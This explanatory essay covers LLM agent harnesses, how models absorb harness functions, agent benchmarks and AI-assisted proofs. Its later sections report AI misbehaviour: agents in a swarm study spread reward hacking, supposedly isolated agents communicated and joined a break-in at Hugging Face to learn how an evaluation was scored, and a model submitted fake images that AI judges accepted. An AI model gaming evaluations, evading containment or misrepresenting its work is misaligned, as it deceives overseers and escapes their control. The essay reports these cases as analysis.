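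Neither a large harness share nor a large model share shows whether a bare model can do a task. Testing that requires running the model without the help in question, as Corrêa and colleagues did in their tool-free planning tests.

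## Harness functions that later models learned

Results from tests without tools go out of date because developers train new models to do things a harness did for older ones. We can call this absorption.

In the best-known case, researchers found in 2022 that language models solved more problems when the prompt led them to work step by step. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, outside researchers first wrapped this method around OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI then developed its own version internally, under the names Q* and Strawberry, and released it as the model o1. ARC Prize expects other harness ideas to take the same path if they are general enough, and to "end up flowing behind the model API layer", the interface through which customers' programs use a company's model.

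However, a company can run a harness behind its API, where customers can't see it. For example, OpenAI offers compaction as an API setting, but the program that carries it out is still separate from the network. A model absorbs a function in the strict sense only if its weights change.

### How training moves a function into the model

Many reasoning models learned to write traces through RLVR. For each problem, developers sample, say, 16 traces, and a program scores each one 1 if it ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If four are right, the average is 0.25, so in a simple version of the method each right trace counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right traces more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns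 nothing from that problem.

Developers can also train a model to imitate successful traces. ARC Prize describes a loop in which a model invents and solves new tasks of one kind, a verifier checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this loop millions of times can prepare the model so thoroughly for that kind of task that it hardly needs to adapt during the test. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two sets of puzzles, intentionally or not. The model may therefore learn something much narrower than a general way of reasoning.

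Some early systems used hand-written rules to decide when to run a search, then put the result into the prompt. To train a model to make this decision itself, developers let it attempt tasks inside a harness that carries out its tool calls, and reward it if the final result is right. The training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote, not those of the text a tool returned. The model learns when to call a tool and what input to send, but the tool itself remains outside the model.

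The same rewards can teach a model to check its work. A model is more likely to reach the right answer if it catches and corrects a mistake in its trace, so training makes such checks more common, even if nobody wrote an example of one. Kambhampati's group describes this as compiling the verifier's signal into the generator. The description fits the mechanism, but when the model is used without the verifier, nothing flags the answers that are still wrong.

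Training can also include context handling. OpenAI trains its models with the same retained reasoning and compaction they use when deployed. The result of a long task then depends partly on what the compacted summary preserved, so training can favor useful summaries.

There are signs that models have become better at compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results for three models with the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The Opus models may also be better at searching, so better summaries may not explain the whole difference.

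The notes that Claude models kept while playing Pokémon show the change more directly. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the game's second town. It had spread its notes over 31 files, two of which covered caterpillar Pokémon in almost the same words. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including one of lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges. The harness stored the files in both cases, but the later model was better at choosing what to write in them.

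### Parts that Anthropic took out

Developers sometimes discover absorption when part of a harness stops being useful. In Anthropic's work on agents that build whole applications, Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it estimated that it was near its context limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". The harness therefore periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Opus 4.5 showed little of this behavior, so Anthropic removed the resets and relied on compaction.

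The next version of the harness had a planner, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that clicked through the program like a user. The generator built one feature at a time, in "sprints". When Opus 4.6 came out, the developer removed the sprints, and the model worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program without them. The evaluator now ran only after the generator had finished a build, but it still found faults, such as clips that users couldn't drag along the timeline and a record button that didn't record anything. The developer also kept the planner, because without it the model built less ambitious applications.

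This account rests on one developer's judgment of a few applications, not on a controlled comparison. It does show that a new model can take over some of a harness's functions but not others, since this model made one part unnecessary but still benefited from two others. An earlier, drastically reduced harness had not matched the original results, and the developer couldn't tell which parts mattered until he removed them one at a time.

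### Help that made little difference

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, measured how much several models gain from the same planning harness. In their pipeline, the model turns a problem stated in ordinary language into PDDL, and a conventional planner solves it. A validator reports errors, and the model chooses among specialized prompts for repairing them or writes a new one, within a budget of four rounds. For comparison, each model also answered the same questions directly. These are the average success rates on four PlanBench tasks:

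| Model | Alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |

Between the two Gemini models, the benefit fell from 15 points to 0.1 (according to La Malfa and colleagues). Gemini 3 Flash had only 2.4 points left to gain, so the benefit couldn't have been large, and it might return on harder problems.

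A model's release date alone doesn't show whether it still needs a given kind of help. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5-mini but did far worse without the pipeline, and gained almost 70 points with it. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 ran with little or no private reasoning, a setting OpenAI lets developers choose.

A small benefit from a harness doesn't prove that the model has learned the harness's function either. GPT-5.4 solved only 5.3% of a set of trip-planning problems alone and 3.3% with the pipeline, so the pipeline failed to supply what the model lacked.

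The same caution applies to a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial harnesses with two of METR's own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

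To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget, which METR suspected was too small, barely changed the result.

METR's result agrees with Liu and Han's finding that a minimal harness did about as well as Claude Code on hard software problems. But METR's earlier tests, going back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, hadn't found major improvements from commercial harnesses either, so its results don't show that the benefit shrank. Claude Code and Codex also serve people who check in on the agent as it works, while METR's tasks run unattended.

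### Pokémon with and without a map

The Pokémon games give a more visible record of what developers removed. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in a harness built by a software engineer unaffiliated with Google. According to the engineer's description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the harness included:

- the player's position, team and map data, read from the game's memory
- a grid drawn over each screenshot
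- a map that filled in as Gemini explored
- two more copies of Gemini with special prompts, one for finding routes and one for puzzles about pushing boulders
- a critic, also a copy of Gemini, that reviewed the game every 25 turns and suggested what to do next

According to Google's description, reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the harness also counted visits to each tile, and Gemini's prompt included an instruction to explore.

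The engineer's project later removed many of these aids. Karten recounts that from the next game onward, Gemini got general tools for writing code, taking notes and defining its own helpers, and used them to build its own route finders and battle advisers. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that by early 2026 Gemini had finished Blue again without the map, the ready-made route and boulder agents, or data on which tiles it could walk on, though it could still write Python programs to find routes.

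By the time Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, the developer of Claude's harness had removed a critic and various hints but added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had both got stuck in a cave where the player must push boulders onto switches. They failed to see the switches or took them for decoration. The zoom tool was probably meant to help with this, but Opus 4.7 recognized the switches without it.

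In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data about the game's state. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed with a harness that showed it only the screen.

A "vision-only" run can still use a harness, because the term describes what the model sees. Anthropic published no code for its run, so a blogger built a similar harness and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (qingze). With it, Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The harness still replaced the history with a summary every 20 turns and put the model's notes back into each prompt.

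The model's reasoning also showed that it knew the game. It wrote that it would have to collect a parcel, 141 turns before it received one. In qingze's *The Brave Wanderer*, the same model and harness played a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, and the training data probably contained no guide to it. In 2,000 turns it made as much progress as a person makes in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It walked past a Pokémon Center, and when a character later sent it to one, it couldn't find the building again. The new game's first areas were also harder to navigate, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

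In 2025, the engineer behind the Gemini harness defended its map by saying that people naturally build mental maps, "something current LLMs can't do independently yet". Fable 5's win shows that a model no longer needs a ready-made map to finish FireRed. But it doesn't show that models have learned to build mental maps well, because Fable 5 could partly rely on remembered guides and still got lost without them.

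### Why harnesses keep growing

Harnesses can still make a large difference for frontier models. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. Some aids become more valuable as models improve. For example, storing notes doesn't help a model much until it is good enough at taking them. In the card game Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that access to stored notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

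Karten's self-revising harness hurt a weak model but helped a stronger one in Pokémon Emerald. Gemini 3 Flash-Lite reached 20% of the game's milestones with a minimal harness and at most 13% with the self-revising one. The much stronger Gemini 3 Pro went from 98% to 100%, while its typical cost fell from $215 to $130. A harness can therefore have benefits that success rates don't measure. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of harness changed a model's success rate by at most eight points but the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

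Harnesses also gain new functions as models take over old ones. Harnesses usually put every tool result into the context. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, the model's BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model took over deciding what to read, but it needed an additional tool to do so. Anthropic concludes that the range of useful harnesses shifts rather than shrinks as models improve.

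Other functions stay in the harness for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. A harness may prompt the user to confirm an action that is hard to undo, or use a second model to judge whether a command is safe. Training the first model to be more careful doesn't replace these checks, because they are meant to work even when that model is wrong.

Training inside a harness can make a model depend on it. OpenAI attributes much of Sol's poor performance in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness to the loss of reasoning that Sol was trained to have available, and says it had seen unexpectedly low scores for this reason before. METR noticed a milder mismatch in Codex, where GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help even though no user was present.

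Karten's team trained an open-weight Gemma model while it played Pokémon Red. Gemma played 256 steps at a time inside the self-revising harness. A scoring model then rated its moves, and a stronger Gemini model supplied better moves for the weak stretches. Training on these corrections helped Gemma get further in the game. But Gemma always played with the harness, so its progress doesn't show that it could play as well without the harness.

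### Limit claims need a date

When a later model learns to do what a harness once did, a claim about the limits of language models can become false without having been wrong when it was first made. The models of 2023 couldn't plan reliably without an outside checker. GPT-5 later succeeded at planning without tools, where GPT-3.5 had solved nothing, but that counts only against the broader claim that autoregressive LLMs in general can't plan reliably without a checker.

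The theorems about a single forward pass still apply when a model learns to do what its harness used to do, because training changes a network's weights but not its number of layers. This learning also doesn't give a frozen network lasting memory.

It is harder to predict which of today's limits will disappear in the same way. According to ARC Prize, reasoning models can automate a domain if the base model knows enough about it and there is exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Web design doesn't meet the second condition. Anthropic found that Claude confidently praised its own mediocre designs, and that making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the designer critical of its own work.

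## Case reports of agents at work

Most paid work, like web design, has no exact test of success. The claim that language models cannot act on their own matters most for such work. The claim is trivially true of a bare model, which can only produce text. But an agent acts autonomously, in the ordinary sense, if nobody steers it between the assignment and the result, even though someone always builds the harness and sets the task.

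### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance jobs. The 240 projects come from 23 fields and took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work, such as an animation, a floor plan or a web app. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

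The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

All these scores are for models with scaffolding, the software that lets them work as agents. For the July tests, according to The Decoder, the testers extended Claude Code and Codex so that agents could operate graphical programs. Each agent had a virtual computer with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first one revised it. The center described the newer models as "paired with stronger agent scaffolding", in a passage that Human Progress reprinted. Since the models and the scaffolding both changed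 after October, nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise to 16.1%. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is better evidence about the models, although Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the others only $50.

The center also tried replacing its human judges with AI. 新智元 reports that the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover that they were fake only by opening the model itself. An agent that checks its own work, or another agent's, may therefore accept work that a client would reject.

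People wrote the briefs, built the harness and judged the results, but the agents did the work in between. The index therefore refutes the claim that no system built on a language model can complete paid work on its own. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the 41.3% enough to establish that Fable 5.2 can do important tasks that were previously impossible. That is fair as a statement about the system, but it still failed at almost three projects in five. Marcus's claim was about *reliable* agents, and no client would call a freelancer with that record reliable. The evidence against his forecast is stronger, because he expected agents to be useful this decade only in narrow uses, and 23 fields are hard to describe as narrow.

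Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to find the relevant background themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

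### Four mathematical results

Mathematical proofs are much easier to check than animations. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This conjecture from 1859 limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as a library of roughly 17 million lines of code. The organizations behind the proof checker Lean and its library, mathlib, endorsed the proof the day after its release, certifying both the formal statement and the proof itself.

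*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described the division of labor. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right counterpart to that setting for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, one step used a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed making the chain √X links long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected fellow mathematicians to fall out of their chairs when they read that. The proof thus came from a mathematician and an AI system working together, with an unknown amount of computing. The Grey Enlightenment blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's infrastructure they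 used.

Three other results from 2026 came about differently:

- **Unit distances.** In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).
- **Aaronson-Ambainis.** In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved this conjecture with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The theorem means that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Lean certified it, and Scott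 Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through it and understood it.
- **Cohen-Lenstra.** In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of this conjecture, which concerns the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) explains that a team of agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems.

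All four results are correct, but that doesn't show who had which ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the Cohen-Lenstra case show what AI can do under an expert's guidance. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is better evidence that an agent can do long research without guidance, if nobody intervened during the three days.

It is easier to identify what people contributed to a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function, from August 2026, and most of their work came after the discovery. Anthropic reports that Claude found the result while working on a task it had been given. Claude then had helper agents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. The agents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had found it before. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Alpöge and a colleague examined the work,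 and another employee helped Claude produce a Lean version.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it alone. He cited Alpöge's extensive guidance, Lean, and the more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had written for mathlib. He doubted that the method would carry over to biology, business or robotics, which have nothing comparable. He compared the method to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov didn't generalize to much else.

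Marcus is right that this was joint work and that exact checking helped. But the case can't show that Claude needed Alpöge, because nobody had Claude try the same problem without him. There is more evidence that Alpöge needed Claude, since mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for 167 years without such help. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also complete freelance projects that no program can grade.

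### How often people still steer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). These figures describe a company's whole way of working, in which people and AI systems share most tasks. About 12% of changes needed no such help, which contradicts both the claim that agents can't work alone and the claim that they usually do.

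The share of changes that people steered doesn't measure how much work they did. A programmer might correct one line or reject the agent's whole approach, and either could count as steering. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, told an interviewer in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict evidence of human steering, because AI can speed up a project that people direct throughout.

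Outside evaluators found a similar mix of ability and dependence at Anthropic. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

### Agents that influence one another

Companies increasingly run many agents at once, and agents can behave differently in a group than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent cheating, and the agents went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256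 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The system studied in these experiments is an agent together with what it sees other agents do. A company that tested each agent separately would have concluded that cheating was rare, which was true of agents working alone.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved a group of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated with one another. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored. People had built the evaluation and its containment but hadn't approved the agents' communication. An investigation after the fact can establish what the agents did, but not whether fewer agents, or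 agents that really were isolated, would have done the same.

### Must claims about danger concern the deployed system?

The damage an agent can do depends on its tools, the computers it can reach, the number of copies running and how quickly people would notice. A network that only assigns probabilities to tokens can't break into anything. Two companies could use the same weights at very different levels of risk. A claim about danger therefore has to concern the system that acts, and a limit of the model alone is relevant only if the rest of the system doesn't make up for it. LeCun's argument that LLMs pose no existential threat because they can't truly plan relies on such a limit.

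Looking only at systems already in use would be too narrow, however, because customers can put a model into a harness its developer never tested, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't control what others add. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a test in one harness can badly underestimate what the same weights can do in another. A safety test before release should therefore use the strongest harness that others could plausibly build. Testing the bare model is still useful because it may show tendencies that would persist in many harnesses.

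LeCun blamed the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed sandboxes. This is also a claim about the system, so it supports judging danger by the whole system. But the model's abilities still matter, because a flawed sandbox leads to a break-in only if the agents inside can find the flaw and use it.

Skeptics can reply that a system is neither general nor autonomous if people have to write its harness, choose its tools and often supply its verifier. They are often right about generality, and testing the system on tasks its builders hadn't seen would show whether they are. But they confuse building a system with steering it when they say it isn't autonomous. Engineers design every part of an autopilot, which then holds a plane on course without their help. The agents in the Remote Labor Index likewise had an elaborate harness but no human guide during a project.

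The reply is stronger when people guide the system throughout. A system that needs an expert's guidance at every stage can't take on more work than the available experts can direct, and it stops being effective when they stop. This limits both its danger and its usefulness. But a narrow system can still be dangerous. One that could only break into computers would be a serious threat, however much work its builders had put into it.

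### What a comparison run would add

A single case can refute a claim that something is impossible if both concern the same unit, whether the model or the system, but it can't show how often such a system succeeds. Anthropic says that before their release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics. Readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many devices and problems they attempted. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by also counting failures.

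A case also can't show which part of the system produced the result. To separate Alpöge's contribution from Claude's, researchers would have to give comparable problems to Claude alone, to Claude with other mathematicians, and to Alpöge with a weaker model. They couldn't reuse the Riemann hypothesis, because later models may have been trained on the published proof. For the Remote Labor Index, they could run Fable 5.2 in the October 2025 harness and an older model in the newest harness.

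In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it less likely that Fable 5 did better only because more skilled people were using it. But this was a pilot with a single task, and since everyone worked with a model, it doesn't show what either model could do alone or how fast people would be without one.

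DeepMind could test its steering figure in a similar way, by letting agents finish a random sample of code changes without help. Reviewers would then compare those changes with the rest, without knowing which were which. If the unaided changes were just as good, people would have been steering more often than the agents needed.
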